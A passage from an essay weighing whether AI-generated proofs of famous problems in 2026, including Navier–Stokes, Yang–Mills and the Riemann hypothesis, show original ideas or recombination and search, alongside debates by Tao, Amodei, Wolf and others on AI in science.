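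The record is good enough to judge whether the five solutions are correct and what they cost, but not yet whether they contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom recast the solution to problem 1 in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found that more natural. He thinks the proof for problem 571 is the most difficult of the five, and that mathematicians will need some time to work out how it relates to earlier work.

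### Finishing what people had begun

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a far more famous result, a proof that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

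Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had learned to build a breakdown by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to one that wasn't smooth, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining step was to find a stack whose total force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

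OpenAI took that step by running about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model for 88 hours, during which they exchanged millions of messages. The computing cost several million dollars. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the copies produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break. OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. The work therefore combined wide search with an existing strategy, and people supplied the most original part of that strategy.

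A dispute over credit makes it harder to tell how much the model added. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related problems, using AI models that included OpenAI's. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of their progress. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, Buckmaster and Alpöge may have done part of the selection.

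Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

In October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of subatomic forces has a rigorous mathematical foundation. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, though they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten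 people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, the proof needed a great deal of expert labour on a known plan, and many able people could have done it in place of one genius. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is far off. An AI proof of that half would be much better evidence of a new idea.

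### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. A zero is an input for which the function gives 0, and the positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao explaining in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

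Anthropic's Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and first produced a smaller result, raising the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check the work, which makes this a clear example of wide search. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, saw no way to get from these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

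On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run it through several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

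The length of the code is a poor guide to the length of the idea, because the code must also prove every background result that Lean's library lacks. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines. At that rate, 17 million lines would correspond to about 255 pages, though the rate must vary widely.

Alpöge's note gives some evidence of how he and Claude divided the work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he hasn't mastered. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the breakthrough came from combining several existing methods, and that Claude proposed important ideas for combining them.

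Tao had named a new connection between areas of mathematics as one of two things that could solve the problem, so although this sounds like recombination, it may be what mathematicians had in mind when they called for a new idea. Alpöge has described only his own side of the collaboration, and nobody has yet written out the argument in a form that specialists can follow. Until someone does, it is too early to say how original the proof is.

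A second proof may help. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before, and they are still checking it. If it holds up, proving the hypothesis will be another example of a discovery made independently more than once, and specialists will be able to compare the ideas in the two proofs.

### Cleverness, intelligence and digestion

Before most of these results, Tao suggested that AI was showing "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. He meant an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. These methods may rely on luck, raw computing power or tricks from the training data, and they work best when strict tests filter out mistakes.

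The description fits the search behind Claude's 67.2%, but it fits the short proof of problem 548 less well. It could also apply to people, including Watson and Crick, who borrowed their method. If improvising with known tricks and checking the results is only cleverness, then some of what people call genius is cleverness too. Tao's distinction concerns how a mind reaches an answer, while the definition of genius used here depends on the achievement, so a system could meet one standard without meeting the other.

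Tao's August essay is more concerned with what happens after a proof is found. He argues that mathematicians want to understand a proof, rewrite it in its natural form and build it into the theory they teach, rather than collect solutions for their own sake. Human authors help by leaving traces of where they struggled, but a polished machine proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Proofs may therefore pile up faster than anyone can absorb them.

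People also chose nearly all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results used in a proof, is often much harder than proving them. An AI that produces a long proof must find many such lemmas itself, so the results count partly against Wolf. But no AI system has yet posed a question that reorganised a field, as Riemann's did, which is the ability Wolf thought was missing.

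### A country of geniuses

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for machines, because it needs no laboratory and software can check the answers. A well-known test in biology had a more modest result. In 2025 Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had answered but not published, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, the system produced the group's answer as its top suggestion, that the DNA uses tails from various viruses.

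*New Scientist* then reported that Google had given the system a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described this DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published and that the system had put them together. The record in this case is clear enough to call the result recombination. It is also close to what Patel had asked for, since the system connected published facts, although the group had made the connection first.

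Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His company sells such models, but he also sets out what would hold them back:

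- Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- Some questions lack data, and more intelligence can't replace it.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and clinical trials slow down change.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

The second item is Ashby's intake limit. Amodei thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around many of the others, for example by designing better experiments.

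Under Amdahl's law, the steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If five of a drug programme's ten years go on trials, instant answers to every scientific question would only double its speed. Amodei replies that trials often take so long because the drugs barely work, and that trials of very effective treatments can finish quickly, as those of the first Covid-19 vaccines did.

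Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because the gene-editing tool depended on later experiments. Scientists first saw the DNA sequences called CRISPR in bacteria in 1987 and took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. Amodei takes this delay as a sign that more intelligence could have led to this use much sooner. But experiments in the 2000s first had to show that CRISPR is part of a bacterial immune system, and another in 2011 identified a molecule the tool needs. A genius with only the data of 1987 could not have known either fact, though she might have thought of the experiments earlier.

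Wolf wrote his essay partly in reply to Amodei, and predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that he underestimated what AI systems could do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists then at Princeton, raised a different objection in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They argue that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, so if the shortage is of people who understand results, a machine that produces more results may only add to those waiting to be understood. Mathematicians now have a large-scale test of that argument, because software has checked hundreds of machine proofs that few people have read.
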